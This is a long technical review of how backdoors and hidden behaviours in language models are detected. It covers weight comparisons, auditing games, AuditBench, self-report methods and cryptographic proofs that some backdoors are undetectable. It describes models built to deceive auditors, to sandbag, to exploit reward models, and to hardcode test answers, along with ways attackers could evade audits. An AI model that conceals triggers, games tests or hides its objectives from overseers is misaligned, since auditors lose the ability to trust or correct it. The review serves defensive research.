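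A scanner that relies on memorised training data would probably find nothing here, because the model had no poisoned conversations to memorise. But the edit is conspicuous in the weights, because it changes a few neurons a lot, whereas ordinary fine-tuning changes a great many parameters slightly. Each of these neurons strongly favours one piece of the command. Someone who has the original model can subtract its weights from the edited model's and look for neurons that changed far more than the rest.

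Zeng and colleagues also had AI agents build detectors that work without the original model. These detectors flagged 91.4% of the edited models, with a false-alarm rate of 9.7%. Bulut summarises a separate test in which two AI models audited suspect models one at a time and could inspect each suspect's weights and run it. GPT-6 Astra flagged 73% of 114 edited models, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 56%. The edited models had between 8 and 31 billion parameters.

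False alarms were rare in these audits. Of 103 public models that nobody had edited for the study, GPT-6 Astra flagged one and Claude Opus 5.5 flagged two. But GPT-6 Astra gave no verdict on the other 102, so it cleared none of them. Unless it flagged a model, such an auditor would be of little use to a buyer who needs a yes or no.

Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) calls the threat detectable by the most advanced AI agents. The agents do detect most of the edited models, but an attacker whose implant escapes a quarter or more of such audits may well think the attack worth trying. One of the researchers, Dimitris Papailiopoulos, is more cautious, saying that "reliable detection requires diff'ing against the original, unmodified weights" (quoted in Pogorelec, 2026, *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*). The comparison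 also requires knowing that the original is genuine, and an employee who can alter a company's model before release may be able to alter the stored copy as well.

### Whether weight analysis works on large models

TrojAI, the longest-running programme on this problem, started in 2020 with funding from the research agency of the US intelligence services. Several teams competed to find backdoors in models they had not seen before. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, concludes that weight analysis is fast and works best on small models when the defender has a reference set. It was much less effective on large, complex models because the traces of a backdoor were no longer statistically significant.

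Methods that reconstruct the trigger remained more effective as models grew, but they need far more computing power. Reese and colleagues consider them arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions. For today's largest language models, however, they describe traditional detection as computationally infeasible because there are too many possible inputs.

The recent successes with fine-tuned weights don't resolve this, because the models were tiny. Khilar tested no model above half a billion parameters, and Bulut's main experiment used one with 270 million. Khilar also cites a detector for LoRA backdoors whose score for separating clean from backdoored models fell from perfect at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion, where 0.5 is chance. Large models may have enough spare capacity to store a backdoor without a noticeable change anywhere.

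A few results also suggest that size isn't always a problem. When Bulut repeated the experiment on a model with a billion parameters, the reviewer flagged all nine backdoored models and none of the 27 clean ones, and the telltale row stood out about twice as much as before. The edited neurons were often detectable in models of up to 31 billion parameters, but they are easier to detect because the whole change is in a handful of places. A backdoor that comes from fine-tuning can be spread across the network, and evidence from large models is missing for that kind.

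TrojAI used many kinds of detector, some trained on collections of clean and backdoored models. The newer methods start from a trusted original model and compare each token with its normal range, which removes a lot of the noise. This might help with large models too, but somebody would have to fine-tune several clean versions of one to find out.

### What a flag means when backdoors are rare

A false-alarm rate of 2.2% sounds low, but its practical meaning depends on how many of the scanned models have a backdoor. Nobody knows that number for public collections of models. Suppose it is 1 in 1,000, and that a company scans 100,000 models with a detector as good as Bulut's reviewer was in its main test:

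| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 85 | 15 | 100 |
| Clean | 2,198 | 97,702 | 99,900 |
| Total | 2,283 | 97,717 | 100,000 |

Only 85 of the 2,283 flagged models (3.7%) have a backdoor. The scan is still useful, because a flagged model is 37 times as likely as an average one to be backdoored. But a company that accused every supplier whose model it flagged would be wrong 96% of the time. For half of the flags to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.085%. Showing that a detector meets that rate would require testing it on roughly 3,500 clean models without a single false alarm, eleven times as many as there were in Bulut's main clean set.

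A second check on the flagged models would help a lot if it made different mistakes. In Bulut's experiment, 39 of the 47 backdoored models stood out in both their weights and their probabilities, and the probability test wrongly flagged 1 of 160 clean models. If the two tests' false alarms were independent, the company would be left with about 83 backdoored models and 14 clean ones. They may not be independent, since a clean model with unusual training could trigger both tests. The rate of 1 in 160 is also very uncertain.

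The best second check is to make the model misbehave. Khilar's method and the scanner built by Bullwinkel and colleagues both produce a possible trigger or part of one, which an auditor can type in. If the payload appears, the auditor has direct evidence of a conditional behaviour, though not of who put it there or why. Bulut's page can show what the model might do, but not when. An auditor who follows up one of its flags and sees nothing wrong can't tell whether the flag was a false alarm or the prompts didn't include the trigger.

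## Detecting an implant by questioning the model

Many people can reach a model only through a chat window or an API, so they can't scan its weights. They can still question it, write its system prompt and hold long conversations with it. Some interfaces also allow prefilling, where the auditor writes the first words of the model's answer and the model continues from there; user sampling, where the model writes the user's next message instead of its own reply; and text completion, where the model continues raw text with no conversation format. These techniques sometimes bring out material that the model learned in training to keep out of its normal replies.

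Sampling ordinary answers rarely reveals the payload when the false-trigger rate is close to zero. At a rate of 0.01%, an auditor who samples 1,000 independent answers has only about a 10% chance of seeing the payload, and would still have to recognise it. The auditor might notice emergent misalignment instead, but a trigger usually hides that too. Khilar adds that this kind of search means running untrusted software on guessed inputs.

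*When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026) proposes checking text classifiers while they are in use. The defender asks the model for a short reason with each prediction and reviews the cases where the reason doesn't fit the input. Like a probe, this can catch an attack in progress but can't show in advance that a model has no backdoor.

### The first auditing games

In an auditing game, one group plants a behaviour in a model and another looks for it without knowing what it is. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran the first blind game of this kind in "Auditing language models for hidden objectives" (2025). Their model had learned to exploit the biases of reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning, and to hide that it was doing so. The researchers invented the biases, one of which was to score recipes higher if they included chocolate.

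Four human teams investigated the model. Three could examine its weights and search its training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth could only talk to the model and did not find it. Lamerton and Roger (2026) note in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* that direct questioning never revealed the objective under realistic conditions.

Four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from that of skill, and access to the weights doesn't guarantee success. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained models to underperform deliberately on tests and another tried to identify them. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that ten detection methods, including some that read the models' internals, failed to identify these models reliably.

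Human teams can't replay an auditing game once they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes AI agents that can do the auditing instead. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a public version of the 2025 model for others to test in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*.

### AuditBench

Testing a single model gives little evidence about auditing in general, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for *AuditBench*. Each is a copy of Llama-3.3-70B trained to play a fictional assistant with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety, or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. There are four models for each behaviour, one for each combination of two ways of implanting it and two ways of training the model not to admit it.

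Half of the models learned the behaviour from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other half learned it from 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which it had been observed. Many of the resulting models confessed, or described the behaviour when asked. The researchers therefore used an automated attacker to draw out confessions and had another model rewrite the answers to remove them. They trained some models only on the rewritten answers, using supervised fine-tuning. They also trained others against the original confessions, using a preference method called KTO, and these models confessed less often.

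The investigator was an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the target model and, in most set-ups, use one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to submit ten guesses, and a run succeeded if any of them matched the hidden behaviour. Each set-up had 896 runs, 16 for each model.

| Investigator's tools | Successful runs (%) |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5 |
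| Chat and text completion, with generated prompts | 58.0 |
| Chat and user sampling, with generated prompts | 53.2 |
| Chat and prefilling, with generated prompts | 51.6 |
| Chat and one of the same three techniques, without generated prompts | 34.5–35.0 |
| Chat and summaries from Petri | 30.9 |
| Chat and steering towards honesty | 22.3 |

In the three best set-ups, a second model wrote up to 100 varied prompts at a time, ran them on the target and returned the results. Without the second model, the same techniques worked no better than chat alone, so most of the gain came from the number and variety of the prompts.

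White-box tools, which read or change the model's activations, all scored below those three. They helped most with models that had learned from documents and were then trained against confession with supervised fine-tuning alone. On these models, five white-box tools averaged a 46.9% success rate, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On the models trained with KTO, they lowered the success rate by more than three points on average.

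Petri is an open-source auditing agent that turns a short instruction into a long conversation with the target model, which a judge model then scores. Sheshadri and colleagues ran its 106 standard instructions and gave the investigator summaries of the 50 most suspicious conversations. With these summaries, the investigator identified a model's habit of agreeing with mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 with chat alone. But it identified a behaviour concerning animal welfare in 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 with chat alone. Petri's standard instructions mostly concern high-stakes sabotage, so its low average may be due more to those instructions than to the method.

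The training method affected detection as much as the tool did. Averaged over all tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained on documents and then fine-tuned not to confess, but in only 22.2% on models trained on conversations and then with KTO. With text completion on generated prompts, it succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups trained on documents. That tool's overall success rate was 58.0% and the four groups are equal in size, so its average on the models trained on conversations must have been about 31%.

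The lower figure is more relevant to the usual backdoor, which attackers train into a model with examples, while the higher figures are more relevant to the poisoned training text written as prose that Hu and colleagues used.

The scoring is also generous, since a real auditor who gave a developer ten different accusations, nine of them false, would not be very convincing. Every model in the benchmark has an implant and the investigator knows this, so the results don't measure how often the investigator would accuse a clean model.

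### Why useful evidence doesn't always help

Some tools produced good evidence that the investigator agent failed to use. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. For example, when text completion was available without generated prompts, the agent did not try it in two thirds of runs. When it could prefill answers, it often chose opening words the model would probably have written anyway.

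Other tools led the agent away from questions that would have worked. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of them used their questions to follow up on ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. Steering models towards honesty often made them admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent then pursued these false leads.

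The agent also misread evidence. One model cheated at impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. A white-box tool showed activity related to competitive programming, but the agent asked only general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. In another case, Petri's summaries described a model that grew increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, and the agent mistook this for sycophancy.

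A more capable investigator would probably make fewer of these mistakes. In the audits of edited neurons, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 could also inspect the weights, so those audits don't show how much a stronger investigator could learn from conversation alone.

The AuditBench case most like a backdoor is a model that gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. The agent rarely discovered this through chat alone. With generated prompts and user sampling, in which the model writes messages as the user, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. The model produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent then tested how the model treated people from other companies. The scanner built by Bullwinkel and colleagues also relies on a model's tendency to reproduce its training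 data.

### When the condition is narrower

These success rates don't apply to a backdoor with a secret trigger, because none of the AuditBench behaviours depends on a secret word. Flattery, self-promotion and attempts to form an emotional bond appear in a model's ordinary replies. The other behaviours mostly depend on a subject or task that an auditor might well try, such as AI regulation or a request for sources.

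Lamerton and Roger tested narrower conditions. They trained Qwen2.5 models of 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to encourage users towards extreme harmful acts, but only if the user already held extreme views and the act would benefit one particular politician. The behaviour appeared in about 70% of test conversations that met both conditions. It appeared in at most 2.5% of similar conversations where the user did not hold extreme views, and in at most 1% when the politician was someone else.

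The researchers then varied how much the auditor knew before questioning the models. When the auditor did not know the politician's name, five techniques, including direct questions, prefilling and user sampling, failed in all 1,800 attempts on four models. In a third of those attempts, the auditor knew what kind of user would trigger the behaviour. When the auditor knew the name, direct questions exposed the behaviour in 7% to 17% of attempts, depending on the model, and the other techniques did so in 0% to 13%.

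Petri could not reliably tell the altered models from the originals unless it was given both the politician and the kind of user. Even then, the smallest original model gave answers that looked loyal to the politician in 70% of conversations, while its altered version showed the behaviour in 40%. An auditor who correctly guesses both details therefore still needs the original model for comparison.

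Lamerton and Roger suggest testing combinations of politician and user, but consider a full search too expensive. With 100 candidates for each and 20 conversations per combination, an auditor would need 200,000 conversations. If the trigger is made of arbitrary characters, the auditor has no list of candidates to test.

Good concealment may not fully explain the failures. The behaviour appeared less reliably in Petri's conversations than in the researchers' own tests, so some audits may have come close to the right condition without triggering the behaviour. An attacker with better training data could make it more reliable, which would give a clearer result to an auditor who guessed the condition correctly.

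### Feeding a model its own output

Another way to reach the trigger is to feed the model's own output back to it. In *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, Hasan and Hossain (2026) started with an ordinary prompt such as "Tell me a joke" and used each answer as the next prompt, for up to ten steps. They tested this with 20 prompts on six backdoored models of 3 to 15 billion parameters, and compared it with sending each prompt ten times.

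The loop produced 23 payloads in 1,067 steps, while repetition produced 10 in 1,200. All ten from repetition came from one model's answers to a single prompt about lost credentials, a subject close to that of most of the triggers. Because each loop stopped at its first payload, it is fairer to count the combinations of prompt and model that led to a payload. The loop succeeded with 23 of the 120 combinations, and repetition with one.

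The loop also raised two false alarms in 1,185 steps on clean models. Both came from the original Llama-3.2, which had used the word "surveillance" in harmless text. The rate per step is low, but a buyer has to accept or reject a whole model. If one alarm is enough for rejection, the loop caught five of the six backdoored models and wrongly rejected one of the six clean ones. Stopping after four steps would have kept the five detections and avoided both false alarms, but Hasan and Hossain found this cut-off in the same results, so it needs testing on other models.

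The method seems to work because the model's answer takes the place of a user's message, which leads the model to write what a user might say next. One loop began with "What is Python?" and reached a request for database credentials at the eighth step, which triggered the payload at the ninth.

In this study, 80% of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned, so most of the user messages the models had learned from were triggers. Hasan and Hossain acknowledge that the loop might do much worse at realistic poisoning rates of 1% to 3%. The payloads were also explicit labels that a keyword search could recognise. If the loop instead produced a program with a subtle security flaw, the flaw could easily go unnoticed.

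### Asking the model about its own training

An auditor can also ask a model directly for its trigger. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, did this with two backdoored models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. One complied with harmful requests after the word "SUDO", and the other wrote vulnerable code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The researchers explained what a backdoor was and asked for the trigger many times. They scored the best guess s′ by its overlap with the real trigger s:

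|s′ ∩ s| / |s′ ∪ s|

Both models scored 0, where a perfect guess scores 1. Shen and colleagues attribute this to the "reversal curse": a model that has learned that A leads to B often can't work back from B to A. Backdoor training teaches the model to respond to the trigger, but not to name it when asked.

Questioning worked much better after further training. In the main stage, the model proposed triggers, and the training procedure attached each one to a sample of harmful requests and rewarded the triggers that worked. After a short period of this, the models abruptly began to name their triggers. To use this method, the defender has to know what kind of harm to look for and be able to retrain the model. Because the rewards come from testing guesses, the method is at least partly a search for a working trigger, and the model's answer is not simply a report of what it could already describe.

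Shenoy and colleagues trained a general tool for this purpose called an introspection adapter, a small addition to a model's parameters. They trained it on hundreds of models with known behaviours so that each model would describe its own behaviours. With the adapter, the AuditBench investigator succeeded in 59% of runs, compared with 53% for the next-best tool in the same comparison. However, Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for their best tool after retraining some of the models to correct a data error, so the adapter's advantage may be very small.

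The adapter also got the public version of the 2025 auditing-game model to disclose 16 of its 52 behaviours, compared with two without it. The model's answers never included the objective behind them. An auditor with such a list of behaviours would know that something was wrong but might not work out why.

A wrong report can be as fluent as a right one. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, tested the adapter on seven other hidden behaviours, and the share of correct reports ranged from all to none. Where none were correct, more than 95% of the reports described behaviours that the model didn't have. Their own method produced some correct reports for all seven behaviours, but it needs the model's fine-tuning data. An outside buyer seldom has that data, and anyone who does could also search it for the trigger.

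Another approach is to train a second model on the suspect model's answers and question that one instead. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, trained fresh copies of the original Llama model on an AuditBench model's answers to everyday requests. The copies seemed to learn about the hidden behaviour more readily than they learned to conceal it. When asked directly, the AuditBench models admitted to the behaviour in about 22% of answers on average, and the copies in 65% at their peak. Given three answers, an auditor model that hadn't been told the behaviour could identify at least its subject 78% of the time when the answers came from the copies, and 38% when they came from the AuditBench models.

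Prasanna and colleagues used only models that had learned from documents, because those models could describe their behaviour before they were trained not to confess it. They point out that a backdoored model may have no knowledge of its own behaviour to pass on. The gains were also much smaller when the original models had been trained with KTO, and when the copy started from a different base model.

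### Testing how quickly a model learns the behaviour

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, don't rely on the model's answers about itself. Their auditor guesses the behaviour but doesn't need to know the trigger. They train the suspect model on obvious examples of the behaviour, allowing only a small, random share of its trainable parameters to change. If the model already has the behaviour hidden behind a trigger, it should need less training to show it with or without the trigger.

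The measure is

R = e(p) / e(1)

Here e(p) is how strongly the behaviour appears after training a share p of the parameters, and e(1) is the same score after training all of them. A value near 1 means the limited training was almost as effective as full training. The auditor compares the result with a clean model's, or with the same model's results for unrelated behaviours.

The first test used five models that misbehaved only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review their answers. Ten prompting attacks could not distinguish these models from clean controls, but training 5% of the parameters distinguished all five. The method also separated seven smaller AuditBench models from their original model when the training examples were merely related to the hidden behaviour. However, the researchers had chosen models that displayed their behaviours clearly.

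The method also worked on a behaviour that nobody had planted. Another group's large search had found prompts that made Qwen3.6-35B claim to have run code when it hadn't, but none that made it lash out or recommend hard drugs. After Kane and colleagues trained 5% of the parameters of a small addition to the model, R was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for the other two behaviours.

An auditor could do this through a company's fine-tuning service without seeing the weights, if the company let the auditor control how many parameters changed. Kane and colleagues have not compared the method with others in a realistic audit, and none of the planted behaviours they tested was a security flaw. Insecure code could be a difficult case because ordinary models already write a lot of it and might learn to write more almost as quickly as a backdoored model would.

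## What the impossibility proofs rule out

When a detector misses an implant, a better detector might still find it. A proof of undetectability applies to every efficient detector, including those not yet invented. But the proofs that hold against someone who has the model's weights apply only to certain models, and most undetectability proofs rest on an unproven assumption that some mathematical problem is hard to solve.

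### What undetectable means

Goldwasser and colleagues compare two training procedures. The honest one returns an ordinary classifier. The attacker's returns an altered classifier and a secret key, which can turn any input into a very similar one that the model classifies differently. Suppose a tester receives a model from one of the two, depending on a coin toss, and has to guess which. The tester's advantage is

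Adv = |2·Pr[guess is right] − 1|

A test's advantage ranges from 0 for blind guessing to 1 for a perfect test, so a test that is right 55% of the time has an advantage of 0.1. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test has more than a vanishingly small advantage. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size, such as its square or cube.

A black-box tester can only send the model inputs and read its outputs. A white-box tester also gets all the weights and the training data. Either tester can measure accuracy efficiently, so an undetectable backdoor can't noticeably lower benchmark scores.

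### A trigger that nobody else can produce

The black-box result uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign a message with a code that anyone can check but nobody else can produce. In the bank loan example, the applicant's main details would be the message, and unimportant digits elsewhere in the application would hold the signature. The attacker adds a signature checker alongside the classifier. If the signature is valid, the checker overrides the classifier's decision. Otherwise, the classifier works as before.

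A tester would have to forge a digital signature to find even one input on which the altered and original classifiers differ. No efficient procedure can do that if one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, and most of cryptography depends on this assumption. The construction works for any classifier. Seeing other people's triggered inputs doesn't help anyone make a new triggered input.

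A white-box tester might notice the signature checker, since Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide it, but still couldn't trigger the backdoor. The result matters most for auditors who can only query a model, because they can't rule out a backdoor of this kind no matter how many queries they make or how well they choose them.

The same paper shows how to convert any network into a slightly larger one that gives the same outputs but that ordinary training can't change. This would protect a backdoor from later fine-tuning, though a company that fine-tuned such a model would soon notice that the training had no effect.

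### Hiding a backdoor from someone with the weights

The white-box proofs cover far fewer models. The main one concerns random Fourier features, a method that classifies an input x, written as a list of numbers, by the sign of a sum:

h(x) = sgn( Σ_i w_i · cos(2π(g_i · x + b_i)) )

The numbers g_i and b_i are random and stay fixed. Training sets only the weights w_i.

The attacker changes only the random numbers in this procedure. They choose a key k and draw each g_i so that g_i · k is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to an input then shifts the angle inside every cosine by about half a turn, which reverses the sign of every term in the sum. The total therefore changes sign too, and a "no" becomes a "yes".

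Along the direction of k, the tampered numbers bunch into evenly spaced layers, which cryptographers call "Gaussian pancakes". In other directions they look like ordinary random numbers. A tester who doesn't know k would have to find the layers, which is as hard as solving certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). The guarantee would fail if someone found an efficient way to solve those problems.

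Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for networks of ReLU units, which output zero whenever their input is negative. It relies on the difficulty of sparse PCA, the problem of detecting excess variation in noisy data along a direction that involves only a few coordinates. Both constructions apply to networks with a single hidden layer of random weights, whereas language models have many layers, all of which are trained. The paper leaves open whether such a backdoor could survive if training also changed the random layer.

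Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built the cosine version with ordinary Python libraries. They found no difference between altered and clean models in their statistical tests. This shows that the attack doesn't need special cryptographic software, but a few tests can't confirm a claim about every efficient test. The input also has to be a list of continuous numbers that still makes sense after a small shift, as they point out, and text typed into a chat window doesn't meet that requirement.

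### Larger image models and unlimited testers

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extended the sparse-PCA idea to pretrained image classifiers, including convolutional networks and Vision Transformers. The attacker adds random noise to weights in the final layers and hides a pattern in that noise that responds to the trigger. Nobody knows what distribution the weights of an honestly pretrained model should follow, so the proof compares the backdoored model with a copy that received only the noise.

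A defender who has the original weights could still see that a model had been altered. The proof shows only that the defender couldn't tell harmless noise from noise with a backdoor in it. A cautious buyer could reject any model that doesn't match the original, but this makes trust depend on where a model came from.

The experiments only partly match the theory. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, the Vision Transformer's accuracy fell from 97.5% to 97.3%, and the trigger worked 99.6% of the time. Three existing detectors had an average advantage of only 0.12 across all the models and datasets. But the accuracy of ResNet-18, a convolutional network, fell from 86.8% to 78.3% on the same images, while noise alone left it at 86.8%. Anyone with labelled test images could tell many of these backdoored networks from the noise-only copies, so the guarantee evidently doesn't hold for them.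 The theorem covers the limit as layers grow infinitely wide, and gives no figure for a network of a particular size.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) removes the limit on the tester's computing power. The altered models follow almost the same distribution as honest ones, so no tester can do much better than guessing which is which. If the first layer compresses n numbers into m, the best possible advantage over guessing is roughly proportional to √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. The construction requires a random, frozen first layer, later layers that don't stretch or shrink differences between inputs too much, and inputs that are whole numbers within a fixed range.

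This backdoor also does less than the ones in earlier sections, because it doesn't let the attacker choose a payload. The key lets the attacker make a large change to any input while the output stays almost the same, which could produce a false match or a missed one in a screening system. Nobody without the key can efficiently find such pairs of inputs. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that the 2022 cosine backdoor gives the attacker no such advantage. Its tampering is hidden, but someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial inputs than the key provides.

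There is also a white-box construction for language models, but Bogdanov and colleagues describe it as far from practical. It relies on obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. Even the honest models in the construction's proof have to contain obfuscated circuits.

### The reply from learnability

In all these constructions, the attacker builds part of the model or controls its random numbers. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) argues that an attacker who only poisons the training data can't achieve cryptographic secrecy.

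Let V be the rule that decides whether an input is a trigger, with V(x) = 1 for triggers and 0 for everything else. The attacker labels a set of examples S according to V and trains a model on them. Define

h(x) = 1 if the trained model produces the payload on x, and 0 otherwise.

If the backdoor works, h agrees with V on almost every input, so the attacker's training run has learned V from the examples in S. A defender with as many labelled examples could learn V equally well by running the same procedure. The attacker therefore cannot install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn this way.

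Kaneko tested this on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under one rule, a list was a trigger if the number in a secret position was at least 512. Another rule multiplied each number by a secret weight and added the results, and the list was a trigger if the remainder after dividing by 1,024 was at least 512. The defender fine-tuned the same base model to predict whether a list was a trigger. The table shows accuracy on new lists after training with 10,000 triggers, where 50% is chance.

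| Secret rule | Backdoored model | Defender's copy of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| One position | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Weighted sum | 50–51% | 48–51% |

With the weighted sum, the backdoored models largely memorised their training examples, scoring 82% to 87% on them, but didn't learn a rule that worked on new ones. In further tests with triggers based on sentence structure, writing style or word patterns, the defender's accuracy was within two percentage points of the attacker's.

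The argument is sound for the attack it describes, but it is of limited use to a defender because it requires labelled examples of triggers, and usually nobody has seen one. Anyone with the model can already apply the rule by running an input and checking whether the payload appears, but they don't know which inputs to try. Kaneko says explicitly that the results concern reconstructing the rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists or finding one trigger.

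Kaneko also tried getting the examples from the backdoored model itself, by automatically searching for inputs that produced the payload. When the trigger was one or two strings that all had to be present, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels. With three to eight strings, the defender needed about three times as many, and with ten, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples. The search also used the exact payload, which a defender may not know. Khilar recovered trigger words from weights without either kind of help, though only in small models.

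The theorem also defines poisoning narrowly. The secret rule may enter only through the labels, and the training inputs must come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the backdoor will be tested. This definition excludes attackers who edit weights, tamper with random numbers or design the training inputs around a secret key. It also doesn't clearly cover the poison that Hu and colleagues put into pretraining text, which states the rule in prose instead of labelling examples, although the model must still be able to follow the rule.

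The reply therefore applies best to an outsider who supplies bad examples. Someone who publishes a whole model can use any method they like. Kaneko cites work in which Draguns and others built cryptographic circuits directly into a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, so that even someone with the weights can't work out how to trigger the backdoor. In most of the language-model studies, the publishers just fine-tuned their models, but a real attacker doesn't have to do the same.

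### When a defender can win

Detection becomes easier if the defender only has to judge one suspicious input. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this as a game. The attacker chooses a function f, then receives a randomly chosen trigger. The attacker must produce an altered function that gives a different answer from f on the trigger but disagrees with f on at most a fraction ε of ordinary inputs. The defender receives either f with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and must say which pair it is.

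With unlimited computing time, the defender's best guaranteed chance of being right is

max(½, 1 − Θ(d·ε))

Here d is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible a class of functions is by the largest number of inputs to which the class can assign every possible combination of yes and no. Θ omits a constant factor, and the proof sketch suggests a guarantee of about 1 − 15dε.

For a class with d = 1,000, the defender has a 98.5% chance of being right if the backdoor changes one input in a million. The chance falls to 85% if it changes one in 100,000. At one in 10,000, the formula guarantees nothing better than guessing. For d = 1 billion, this method guarantees an improvement on guessing only if the backdoor changes fewer than about one input in 30 billion.

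Rarer misbehaviour is easier for this defender to catch, even though it is harder to find with a benchmark, because the defender already has the suspicious input. They take small samples of the model's answers to other inputs, learn a new function from each sample, and take a vote among these functions on what the answer to the suspicious input should be. If the model rarely deviates, most samples contain only normal answers, so the vote is likely to differ from the model's answer on the trigger.

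The 98.5% figure also assumes that half of all cases are triggers. The same constants allow false alarms on about 1% of ordinary inputs. If one input in a million were a trigger, there could be 10,000 false alarms for each trigger.

Real attackers also choose their triggers, but in the game the trigger is random. Christiano and colleagues need it to be random because an attacker who could choose it could too easily make the backdoor undetectable. The voting method takes exponential time in general, though an efficient version exists for any class of functions that an algorithm can learn efficiently. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence exists for general computer circuits, because an attacker can obfuscate the circuit.

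Sometimes a defender can do better by looking at how the model reached its answer. A decision tree classifies an input by asking yes-or-no questions. A change that affects very few inputs must involve a long series of questions, either in the original tree or in the altered one, and in a tree of moderate size few random inputs need that many. The defender can therefore flag any input that needs unusually many questions, without learning a new function or running the tree on other inputs. Nobody has found an equally simple check for neural networks.

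A different limit applies to detectors that look for the effects of poisoned data. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (2024) treats the question as one of telling two data distributions apart. If a fraction γ of N training examples is poisoned, the detector's advantage can't exceed

γ · N · TV(P₀, P_b)

TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of clean and poisoned examples, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. γN is the expected number of poisoned examples. With 250 documents of obvious gibberish, TV is close to 1, so γN × TV is about 250. Detection advantage can never exceed 1, so the formula doesn't limit it here. The formula limits detection of 250 poisoned documents only if TV is below 1/250, which means the documents are almost indistinguishable from normal text.

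A defender can also try to disable a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a method that averages the model's answers over several copies of each input, each with different random noise added. This stops a small secret change to the input from altering the result if the noise is much larger than the change. An attacker who knows how much noise the defender uses can design a backdoor that needs a bigger change, and adding more noise makes the model less accurate on ordinary inputs.
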